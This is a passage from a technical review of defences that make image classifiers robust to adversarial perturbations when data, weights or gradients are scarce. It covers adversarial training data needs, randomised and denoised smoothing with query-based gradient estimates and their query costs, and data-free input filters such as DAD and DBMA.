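Ordinary learning is trivial because the sign of the tiny entry always gives the correct label. But an attacker can set that entry to zero, and the learner then needs the lookup table to classify the input. With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 entries, which gives about 4.2 million patterns. The training data covers at most 1.2% of them and the learner can only guess the rest, so robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. The lookup table itself is a perfectly robust classifier, but the number of examples needed to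 learn it grows exponentially with the dimension.

Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the lookup table's structure in the photographs of CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between images each accounts for. The last 2,560 of the 3,072 patterns together account for only about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network given only those patterns still classified 85% of test images correctly. A network trained for robustness on the same patterns got 9%, about what guessing would give, because a small change to an image can erase them.

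The 16 strongest patterns account for 72% of the variation in the images, but an ordinary network that used these patterns alone classified only 43% of test images correctly. Some of the "non-robust features" that Ilyas and colleagues describe are therefore directions in which the images hardly vary. Adversarial training stops the network from relying on these features, so it needs more examples to learn from those that remain.

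### What happens with real images

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each subset size they kept the best result over several training budgets and model sizes, so that a poor choice of settings would not be mistaken for a shortage of data. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. SVHN has enough images that clean accuracy levelled off while robust accuracy was still improving.

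Prach and Lampert measure the effect by certified accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within a stated radius alters the answer. They used networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain why such a network gives a guarantee with little extra computation. The answer cannot change if the change to the input, measured in the ℓ2 norm, is smaller than the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. For the usual radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, that gap must be about 0.2.

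When Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. They kept the total computation the same by making more passes over the smaller subsets. On this trend, a defender with 5,000 labelled images instead of 50,000 would lose about 17 points. MNIST and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, fitted the same S-shaped curve, which is flat when data are very scarce and flattens again near the top. Longer training on the same images also helped, but much less, and the benefit wore off.

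The trend in these figures is useful, but the figures can't be compared directly with the robust accuracies in the previous sections. The usual CIFAR-10 budget lets an attacker change every value by 8/255, which can add up to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, twelve times the radius used here.

Long training can also reduce robustness. In many runs of adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak avoids the fall, but the defender must hold back some labelled images from training to detect it, and a defender with little data has few to spare. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) attributes its own classifier's modest results on CIFAR-10 to overfitting on the dataset's limited data, and notes that rival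 methods avoid this problem by using synthetic images, 20 million in one case.

A network too small or too restricted to learn a robust rule would also score badly on test images. Prach and Lampert checked for this by training two of their guaranteed networks for 3,000 passes through the data without the usual random crops and flips. Both fitted the training images robustly but did much worse on test images. They also trained one architecture with different settings of the loss function, and it reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, but never both. These architectures can therefore generalise and can fit the training data robustly, but nobody has yet got them to do both at once with 50,000 images.

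### Unlabelled images

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, so a defender who needs more data can use unlabelled images. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the few labelled images they have, uses it to label a large unlabelled collection, and then trains the robust model adversarially on both sets. Prach and Lampert note in reviewing earlier work that these automatic labels, or pseudo-labels, should be fairly accurate as long as nobody has tampered with the images.

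The Gaussian model suggests why unlabelled data could work. In this model, one labelled example is usually enough to label new ones with at most 1% error. The many further examples needed for robustness can then be unlabelled, since they mainly serve to average out the noise.

The method doesn't need more labels, but it does need suitable unlabelled images. A hospital may have thousands of suitable scans, while a firm that recently bought its model may have none. If the first classifier is poor, many of its pseudo-labels will be wrong, and the robust model will learn to predict those wrong labels even when an image is perturbed.

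### Images from generative models

The other common reply is to generate more images. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. They trained it on CIFAR-10's own training images and used it to make new pictures of each class, a million in all according to Prach and Lampert.

Some generated pictures don't match the class they should show. To find these, Hu and colleagues took a classifier that other researchers had pretrained on 940 million images and retrained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. They scored every generated picture by this classifier's confidence in the intended label and threw away the lowest-scoring 20%.

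The million extra images depended on 940 million others, which a small defender could never collect. But Hu and colleagues also measured results without the filter and found that its effect was small. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 36/255 with their final architecture.

| Training images | Filter | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | – | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| Real and generated, 1:1 | No | 76.1% | 47.3% |
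| Real and generated, 1:1 | Yes | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| Real and generated, 1:3 | Yes | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | Yes | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Nearly all the benefit came from a generator trained only on the original dataset. The filter accounted for 0.4 of the 8.9-point gain on CIFAR-10. It added 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, because the generator produces images of the wrong class more often when there are 100 classes.

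That helps a defender with 50,000 labelled images much more than one with 500. A generator trained on 500 images is unlikely to produce much beyond near-copies of them. The defender would have to start from a generator that someone else trained on a large collection, and would then be relying heavily on outside data. That collection would also need to include images similar to the defender's own, which is plausible for cats and trucks but less so for a factory's circuit boards.

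The generated images help even though the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because generated images are easier to classify on average. Networks with a guarantee have limited capacity, and they use much of it to memorise outliers and borderline cases. Adding easy images leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary. Training on generated images alone gave a worse result than training on the mixture, so the real photographs still contribute something.

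This explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that similar networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly. Hu and colleagues think the networks have too little capacity, but Prach and Lampert think capacity is not the current bottleneck. Training time may explain part of the disagreement, since fitting the data robustly took thousands of passes. Prach and Lampert also found that adding more generated images brought diminishing gains when the network's size was fixed, so a defender who gets enough data may then be limited by the network's capacity.

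### How far more data can go

If generated images are cheap, a defender could in principle keep adding them. To see where this leads, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect synthetic data, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is what remains however large both become. E is higher for lower-quality images, so poor images lower the ceiling no matter how many of them there are.

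The fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Approaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues translate into roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations. They generated 300 million distinct images to train it, or 6,000 for every real one in the training set.

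The ceiling agrees closely with the paper's estimate of human accuracy on attacked images, 90.46%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three members of the research team did the classifying and saw only the images that had fooled the model, on the assumption that people would get all the others right. The curve also extrapolates very far from results on one dataset and one family of networks. Still, even if the estimate of 10³⁰ were a thousand times too high, the compute required would be about a million times what the best model used.

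Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record-holder by about one point, with the same amount of computation, by training a smaller network on more images. Their network had 79 million weights, while the previous record-holder had 267 million, which was too many for the number of images it had trained on.

The newest entry in July 2026 on RobustBench, the leaderboard from which Bunzel took the 186 defended models, dated from 2024. Its best ImageNet model has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models, 29 used no photographs beyond ImageNet's own training set of about 1.2 million. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 500 per class instead of 5,000. Its best robust accuracy is 44.78%, against 75.28% for CIFAR-10. The shortage of examples per class probably explains only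 part of this difference, because telling 100 classes apart is harder in any case.

More data seems to help less when a model's training does not aim at robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the average success rate of attacks by 3.2 percentage points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by 13.4. The most robust model was trained on a carefully selected dataset, and rivals trained on about 155 times as much data came close to matching it but did not. The attacks were visible changes of unlimited size, such as coloured masks, image corruptions and artistic styles, so these results are weak evidence about attacks restricted to small changes.

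### Starting from someone else's model

For a defender with a small dataset, the most practical option is often to start from a network that someone else trained on a large one. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, nearly half of respondents already adapted third-party models, though not necessarily for robustness. In robust fine-tuning, the defender adversarially trains some or all of the pretrained network's weights on their own images. The network has already learned general visual features from the larger dataset, so it should need fewer new examples.

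*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained architectures on six datasets, with two loss functions and three ways of updating the weights, and measures each of the 1,440 combinations under five kinds of perturbation. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, even though attention-based networks and robust pretraining are becoming more popular. A defender who cannot find a published robust model to start from for their kind of data may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than they expect.

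Fine-tuning still requires the weights and some labelled images. A defender with no images has to protect the model another way, such as by filtering its inputs. The choice of attacks to train against also matters. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard pretrained network, on ImageNet photographs, half of them covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks handled masks of other shapes well but not masks in new colours, even though they were trained using the whole ImageNet training set.

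## Making a model robust through queries alone

A customer who has only API access to a model cannot retrain it, but they can put their own component between the incoming pictures and the model. Early components cropped, rescaled or reconstructed each picture to remove adversarial changes, but attackers got through by designing their attacks around them. Randomised smoothing offers a way to avoid this cycle of attack and defence, with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any classifier, including one the defender cannot inspect.

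### Voting under noise

The defender makes many copies of an input x, adds fresh random noise to each, has the classifier f label them all, and returns the most common label. This procedure amounts to a new classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value.

An attacker who changes x by δ only moves the centre of a wide cloud of noisy copies. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14. An attack of length 0.5 is far shorter, and the clouds around x and x + δ overlap by about a third. This overlap limits how much the share of votes for each class can change, whatever f is.

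Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much the vote can shift. Suppose the winning class gets a share p of the votes around x. Among all classifiers that would give this share, the worst for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. For that classifier, an attack of length ‖δ‖ lowers the winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The class keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, which is the case whenever

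‖δ‖ < R, with R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. No larger radius is provable from p and σ alone, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond R. A second version of the formula also uses the runner-up's share, p₂, and gives R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify a radius when the winner has less than half the votes, while the simpler one cannot.

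Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound that p almost certainly exceeds. They put this bound into the formula, and the chance of issuing a wrong certificate was at most 0.1% per input. The procedure abstained if the bound was one half or less.

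Certifying a large radius takes many queries even in the best case, where every noisy copy gets the same label. After n unanimous answers, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For σ = 0.25, this bound gives the following radii.

| Radius to certify | Share of votes the winner must have | Queries needed if all answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 301 |
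| 0.75 | 99.87% | about 5,100 |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | about 218,000 |

More noise extends the certified radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best noise level for radius 0.5 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. The best level for radius 3.0 gave 44% and 12%.

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the weights and knows the whole procedure, so gradient masking cannot make it look stronger than it is. But it covers only changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. A radius of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture allows each value to change by about 2.3 brightness levels, well short of the usual ℓ∞ budget of eight. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. An attacker inside the radius may still be able to make the system abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

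### A denoiser in front of the model

The theorem applies to any classifier, but it certifies very little robustness for an ordinary one. A network trained without heavy noise often misclassifies noisy pictures, so the most common label gets a low share of the predictions. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the network on noisy pictures, which again requires access to the weights.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser D in front of the unchanged network f. The system takes its vote over f(D(x + η)), where η is Gaussian noise added by the defender. The certificate remains valid because D and f together are another classifier. D only has to remove the Gaussian noise, a problem engineers have worked on for decades. It doesn't have to find or remove the adversarial change, which may be very hard.

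The combined loss for training D, in the form that later query-based methods adopted, is the average over pictures x and noise η of

‖D(x + η) − x‖² + γ × CE( F(D(x + η)), f(x) ).

The denoising term on the left measures how far the cleaned picture is from the original, pixel by pixel. The stability term on the right compares the protected model's scores F for the cleaned picture with the label f(x) that the model gives the original. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of this mismatch, and γ sets the weight of the stability term. Because the target label comes from the model itself, the defender needs pictures but no human labels.

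The stability term matters because a picture can look clean to a person and still be misclassified. Denoisers that Salman and colleagues trained for stability left strange artefacts in the pictures but gave better certificates than those trained only to restore the pixels.

To train D, the defender has to know how the loss changes with D's weights θ. Write z = D(x + η) for the cleaned picture and L for the stability term. By the chain rule,

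∂L/∂θ = ∂z/∂θ × ∂L/∂z.

The defender built the denoiser, so they can compute ∂z/∂θ. But ∂L/∂z depends on how the model's answer changes as its input changes, and computing it takes the model's weights, which the defender doesn't have when the model is a black box. Attackers estimate the same kind of gradient to alter a picture, but they need it for only one picture at a time. The defender needs a new gradient for every training picture on every pass through the data, because the denoiser keeps changing.

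### Taking the gradient from surrogate models

Salman and colleagues used gradients from surrogate classifiers they had full access to, in place of the target's missing gradient. They trained the denoiser to keep the surrogates' predictions stable, then placed it in front of a target not used in training. This method doesn't query the target until the system starts classifying. It relies on the same similarity between separately trained models that makes transfer attacks work.

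The table shows certified accuracy at radius 0.5. For each entry, Salman and colleagues took the best of several noise levels and denoisers.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with no denoiser | 3% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained on surrogates | 20% | 31% |
| Denoiser trained with the target's gradients | 41% | 33% |
| Target itself trained on noisy pictures | 45% | 52% |

Having only surrogates lowered the score by two points on ImageNet and by 21 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure is probably optimistic because the surrogates, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, were smaller networks from the same family as the target, ResNet-50, and were trained on the same photographs. For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues used 14 surrogates of many designs, also trained on the target's dataset. A single surrogate did about as well as 14 if the denoiser had first learned to restore pixels, but a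 denoiser trained for stability from the start needed all 14.

They also tested four commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models and training data they could not see. They treated the highest-ranked label as each service's answer and certified 100 ImageNet pictures using 100 noisy copies of each. On all four services, smoothing with a denoiser certified more predictions than smoothing alone. The certified radii were small because, with σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most about 0.375.

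These services recognise everyday objects, for which good surrogates are easy to find. Zhang, Yao and colleagues object in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (2022) that choosing a surrogate requires knowing the target's model type and task. A defender without medical expertise, for example, may not know which model could stand in for a hospital's diagnostic system. The defender could build a surrogate by copying the target, but this takes many queries even for a handwritten-digit classifier.

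### Estimating the gradient through queries

Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the missing gradient from the target's own answers, using finite differences as query attackers do. Their simplest version changes the cleaned picture in q random directions u₁ to u_q, each of length 1, and combines the results:

estimate = (1/q) × Σ (d/μ) × [ L(z + μuᵢ) − L(z) ] × uᵢ.

Here d is the number of values in the picture and μ is a small step, set to 0.005. Each query gives the slope in only one direction. The average over all directions is very close to the true gradient, but a single estimate is mostly noise, with a squared length about d times that of the gradient. Averaging over q directions reduces the variance to the order of d/q. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so with 192 directions d/q is 16, and the error is about four times as long as the gradient.

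The alternative is to change one coordinate at a time. This coordinate-wise estimate has no noise from the choice of directions, but it needs q = d queries, or 3,072 for each picture at each training step.

Zhang and colleagues made query-only training practical with an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture's 3,072 values into 192 numbers, and the decoder turns those back into a picture. If the defender treats the decoder as part of the black box, the black box's input has only 192 dimensions. They call the defence ZO-AE-DS, for zeroth-order, autoencoder and denoised smoothing.

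Before the defence is trained, the autoencoder learns to reproduce ordinary pictures, which takes no queries. The defender then freezes the decoder and trains the denoiser and encoder together:

1. Add noise to a training picture, run it through the denoiser, and have the encoder compress the result into 192 numbers, z.
2. Decode z into a picture, send that picture to the protected model, and compute the stability loss from the scores that come back.
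3. Raise one of the 192 numbers by 0.005, decode again, and send the new picture. Do the same for each of the other numbers.
4. Divide each change in the loss by 0.005. The 192 results form a vector a, which is the estimated gradient of the loss with respect to z.
5. Hold a fixed and compute how the single number a · z changes with the weights of the denoiser and encoder. This gives the product in the chain rule without storing a huge table of derivatives.
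6. Add the gradient of the denoising term, which does not involve the protected model, and update the weights.

The decoder has to stay frozen because it comes after z, so updating it would require the gradient at the model's own input, in all 3,072 dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, a standard classifier, as the black box.

| Defence | Uses the model's gradients? | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
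|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on noisy pictures | Yes | 76.44% | 60.64% | 41.19% | 21.11% |
| Denoised smoothing | Yes | 71.80% | 51.74% | 30.22% | 11.87% |
| Denoised smoothing with autoencoder | Yes | 75.97% | 59.12% | 38.50% | 18.18% |
| Direct query version, 192 random directions | No | 44.81% | 19.16% | 5.06% | 0.30% |
| ZO-AE-DS, 192 random directions | No | 63.13% | 45.69% | 27.84% | 10.89% |
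| ZO-AE-DS, 192 coordinates | No | 72.23% | 54.87% | 35.50% | 16.37% |

Without the autoencoder, replacing gradients with queries cut certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 30.22% to 5.06%. With the autoencoder and the coordinate-wise estimate, it rose to 35.50%. The autoencoder mattered more than the number of queries, since ZO-AE-DS with 20 random directions reached 17.85%, over three times the result of the direct version with 192.

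The autoencoder helps even when gradients are available, possibly because compression smooths the picture further, so 35.50% against 30.22% does not show that queries work better than gradients. The comparable figure with gradients is 38.50%, three points higher than with queries alone, and clean accuracy is just under four points higher. With VGG-16, another standard network, as the protected model, the gap at radius 0.5 was only 0.2 points.

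Zhang and colleagues give the variance of the noise as 0.25, which would make σ 0.5, but the accuracies they report fit σ = 0.25 better. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images had 77% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 and 65% at σ = 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also used the method to protect a network that reconstructs digits from incomplete measurements rather than classifying them. An attack of ℓ2 length 1 raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.112 to 0.346. With ZO-AE-DS, the error under attack was 0.164, almost the same as when the defence was trained using the network's gradients. The test used only one attack, so the result does not guarantee robustness.

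### Larger pictures and better denoisers

Larger pictures force the defender to choose between sending more queries and compressing harder. STL-10, a dataset of 96 × 96 photographs with relatively few labels, has nine times as many values per picture as CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues compressed each picture to 576 numbers. At radius 0.5, ZO-AE-DS certified 26.70% of test pictures, compared with 34.85% for the same design with gradients and 9.58% for the direct query version. Its clean accuracy was 45.67%, about 31 points below the 76.6% of the classifier alone.

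On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the autoencoder compressed 150,528 values into 1,152, the compression reduced certified accuracy more than the lack of gradients did. Plain denoised smoothing with gradients reached 68.87% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Adding the autoencoder lowered this to 53.60%, and replacing the gradients with queries lowered it further to 43.13%.

*DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) dropped the autoencoder. Its method, designed for training whole networks without gradients, also measures one coordinate at a time, but only for a changing subset of them. A query-based pruning technique sets how many coordinates to measure in each layer. With the same ten classes and the same 1,152 queries per estimate, DeepZero reached 61.80% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 86.02% clean accuracy. Denoised smoothing with gradients scored seven points higher on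 certified accuracy and about three points higher on clean accuracy.

Another remedy is a denoiser that preserves more detail. In *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023) used a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it again. Shortcuts carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. They kept the part of the loss that compares the model's labels for the original and cleaned pictures, and added terms that bring the model's scores for the two closer together, both for each picture and across the whole collection.

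On CIFAR-10, their defence reached 38.31% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 without an autoencoder and 42.90% with one, compared with 33.21% in their own rerun of ZO-AE-DS. On STL-10, the new defence reached 47.31% certified accuracy and 68.29% clean accuracy, compared with 26.10% and 44.78% for ZO-AE-DS. One would expect such gains on the larger images if lost detail had been the main problem there.

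The denoiser may account for less of the improvement than the title suggests. When Verma and colleagues trained it with only the label-matching term, it certified 36.01% on CIFAR-10, so nearly seven of the ten points gained over ZO-AE-DS came from the additional loss terms. Some of the figures are also hard to explain. At radius 0.75, the version with the autoencoder certified 30.23% with 20 queries per estimate but only 23.21% with 192, although more queries should give a more accurate gradient. The improvement over ZO-AE-DS is large enough to be believable, but a difference of a few points is not a safe basis for choosing between versions.

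### The query bill

One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures takes 9.6 million queries, at 192 per picture. Zhang and colleagues trained for 600 passes, for a total of 5.76 billion queries. The unshifted picture in step 2 adds one query per picture per pass, or another 30 million over the whole run.

At an illustrative price of one dollar per thousand queries, the 5.76 billion queries would cost 5.76 million dollars. At 1,000 queries a second, they would take 67 days. Zhang and colleagues could use this method because their "black box" was a network running on their own graphics processor. One pass took about 29 minutes, at roughly 5,500 queries a second, compared with one minute when they used gradients. All 600 passes would take 12 days with queries, compared with ten hours with gradients.

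An attacker can often alter a picture to fool the model with fewer than 1,000 queries, so the queries the defender needs for training would be enough for more than five million such attacks. The defender makes them only once and then protects every later input. Even so, few services would accept that many queries. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only about one respondent in six set no limit on queries. Millions of nearly identical pictures would also look very much like an attack to the model's owner.

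There are cheaper versions, but most give up some accuracy.

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Queries to the protected model | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates only (Salman and colleagues) | None | 20% |
| ZO-AE-DS, 20 random directions | 0.6 billion | 17.85% |
| ZO-AE-DS, denoiser trained first without queries, then 200 passes | 1.92 billion | 26.26% |
| ZO-AE-DS, 192 coordinates, 600 passes | 5.76 billion | 35.50% |
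| U-Net with autoencoder (Verma and colleagues) | 11.52 billion | 42.90% |

The figure for surrogates is only roughly comparable because it comes from separate experiments in which Salman and colleagues could choose the best noise level. The figure for the U-Net is double that for ZO-AE-DS because Verma and colleagues' formula shifts each coordinate both up and down. A smaller autoencoder might be the best way to save queries. Halving the compressed size to 96 numbers would halve the number of coordinates to query, and when Zhang and colleagues did this in a test with gradients, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell by only 1.4 points.

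After training, every prediction still requires a vote. With 100 noisy copies, one customer request becomes 100 API requests, and after about 58 million predictions, voting will have used as many queries as training did. Cohen and colleagues found that the vote abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Certificates take even more queries. At 100,100 queries each, certifying the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 takes about a billion. Salman and colleagues used 10,000 copies per certificate instead of 100,000, which takes fewer queries but certifies smaller radii. A defender does not need a certificate for every prediction, but does need a good number of them to know how much protection the system gives.

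Some of this sampling is avoidable. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a scheme that starts with 100 noisy copies of an input and moves on to 1,000, then 10,000, then 120,000, only if the previous number fails to certify the desired radius. *RRISE* (2026) notes that such schemes reduce the average number of copies but still send some to the model for every input, and proposes training a separate model to estimate the radius instead.

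### What the defender still needs

This method works with query access instead of the model's weights, but it still needs training data. Zhang and colleagues trained the denoiser and autoencoder on the same CIFAR-10 pictures that the protected model had learned from. A customer would have to use pictures they had collected themselves. These need no labels, but they should resemble the system's inputs, since an autoencoder trained only on animals is likely to blur the details of a circuit board. None of these experiments measured how much certified accuracy falls when the defender's pictures differ from the model's training data.

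The defender also needs scores, because finite differences do not work with labels alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* makes this point about attacks. An owner who hides the scores to hinder attackers also prevents a customer from training this defence. Voting and certification need only labels, so a denoiser trained on surrogates would still work.

Recent research has mostly moved to denoisers that don't need the classifier's gradient. Both *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) use diffusion models, which are trained to remove Gaussian noise. A defender who can obtain one trained on suitable pictures can set it to the right noise level and skip the 5.76 billion training queries. The cleaned pictures still differ somewhat from those the classifier was trained on, a mismatch that *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate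 Shift* (2025) tries to correct. Better denoisers have not removed the basic trade-off. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, randomised smoothing can still certify only against small attacks, and it lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs.

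## Filtering inputs when the training data are missing

ZO-AE-DS doesn't need the protected model's weights, but its denoiser needs images similar to the model's training data. Many defenders have no such images. A hospital may be unable to share patient scans along with a model, and companies rarely give away data that were expensive to collect and label.

A defence is data-free if it works without the protected model's training data, and black-box if the defender doesn't need the model's weights. A defence can be one without being the other. *DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) proposed a filter for a defender who has the weights but not the training data, and *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023) refined it. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method, DBMA, for a defender who has neither. Purification,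 which tries to remove adversarial changes from an input before it reaches the model, can also work without either if someone else has already trained a suitable purifier.

| Defence | Protected model's weights | Its training data | What the model must return | Outside data or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes, and it changes them | Yes | – | Optional |
| ZO-AE-DS | No | Yes, but not the labels | Scores | None |
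| DAD and DAD++ | A copy to run, left unchanged | No | Raw scores | An unrelated labelled dataset and a batch of unlabelled inputs |
| DBMA | No | No | Scores, or labels with another copying method | Images for training a generator |
| Compression purifier | No | No | Only its answer | Usually a pretrained compression model |
| Diffusion purifier | No | Often | Only its answer | Otherwise a diffusion model for similar images |

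### Detecting attacked pictures and blurring them

Attacks on ordinary networks tend to alter a picture's high frequencies, the fine detail that varies from one pixel to the next. People largely ignore this detail, but networks rely on it. Blurring every picture would remove much of the attack, but it would also make the network much less accurate on clean pictures. DAD therefore tries to detect attacked pictures and blurs only those.

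A detector normally learns from clean and attacked versions of the model's own data. Nayak and colleagues got round this in three steps:

1. They trained a classifier on an unrelated labelled collection, such as Tiny ImageNet, and attacked it.
2. They trained a small network to tell the attacked pictures from the clean ones, using only the classifier's raw scores.
3. They connected this small network to the protected model's scores and adjusted it on unlabelled inputs, half of them attacked.

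The adjustment minimises

L_ent − 0.8 × L_div + 0.3 × L_pseudo.

The first term is low when the detector is confident about each picture. The detector could satisfy that term alone by labelling every picture clean, so the second term rewards an even split between "clean" and "attacked" across the batch. The program also sorts the pictures into two groups by similarity, and the third term trains the detector to agree with that grouping.

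An even split was right for this experiment because every test picture appeared once clean and once attacked. The detector in DAD++ still worked with two clean pictures for every attacked one, and with two attacked for every clean one. But in most real services nearly all inputs are presumably clean, and attacks might be as rare as one in thousands. The detector also can't adapt to attacked pictures until the defender has received some.

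With a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10, the adapted detector recognised 91.42% of the pictures altered by AutoAttack and wrongly flagged 0.04% of clean ones. Against projected gradient descent, it recognised 92.64% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 4.63% of clean ones. At that second false-alarm rate, a service where one picture in a thousand is an attack would have about 46 false alarms per attack.

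DAD blurs a flagged picture using a Fourier transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of waves ranging from broad to fine. It discards the waves finer than a cutoff, called the radius, and turns the rest back into a picture. The best radius varies from picture to picture, so the program tries every even radius from 2 to 16. For each one, it measures how similar the blurred picture is to the original input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has the model label the blurred picture ten times with dropout, which switches off random units in the network. If the label is usually the same as before blurring, the blurring has probably not removed the attack. The program increases the radius until the share of unchanged labels reaches the similarity score, then uses the last radius before that.

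With a perfect detector, this correction would correctly classify 40.25% of the AutoAttack pictures, compared with 24.82% for a random radius. With the real detector, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 37.37%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.07% to 93.05%. That small loss was the best case, as clean accuracy fell to 89.01% when the detector had adapted to projected gradient descent and to 85.49% with a third attack.

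The analysis in *DAD++* reveals a weakness in the correction. In effect, the program picks the largest radius at which the model's answer still differs from its answer to the original input. This helps if the first answer was wrong, but if the detector flags a clean picture, the correction replaces a right answer with a wrong one. An attacker who knows this may not need to fool the classifier, because they could alter a picture just enough to trigger the detector, and the correction would then cause the error. Neither paper's main experiments include such an attack.

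DAD++ uses the detector's confidence to reduce the damage from false alarms. It sets a minimum radius equal to the picture's width times the probability that the picture is clean. For a picture 32 pixels wide, the minimum is about 28 at a probability of 90%, which leaves almost all the detail, and about 3 at 10%. In tests with projected gradient descent attacks on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the original version lowered clean accuracy from 75.33% to 63.05%, while DAD++ lowered it only to 70.97%. Robust accuracy was lower with DAD++, at 28.93% instead of 30.60%.

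The choice of unrelated data matters too. Clean accuracy on the same bird photographs was 65.34% with a detector first trained on greyscale pictures of clothes, and 75.32% with a different network trained on house numbers. A defender probably could not have predicted that house numbers would work better for birds.

All these figures come from attacks computed on the classifier alone, without the detector or the blurring. Nayak and colleagues compare DAD's 37.37% with five defences that use the training data and score between 38.50% and 54.43% against AutoAttack. The comparison favours DAD because those defences change the model itself, so an attack on the model targets the whole defence. Nayak and colleagues also note that DAD is not strictly a black-box defence, since its detector needs the model's raw scores.

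### Defending a model known only through its answers

DBMA starts with the same steps as a model-copying attack. The defender uses outside images to train a generator to produce pictures that the protected model classifies with high confidence. They then train a surrogate to match the protected model's predictions on these synthetic pictures, and attack the surrogate to get an adversarial version of each picture. The surrogate stands in for the protected model, the synthetic pictures for its training data, and the adversarial versions for the attacks it might face.

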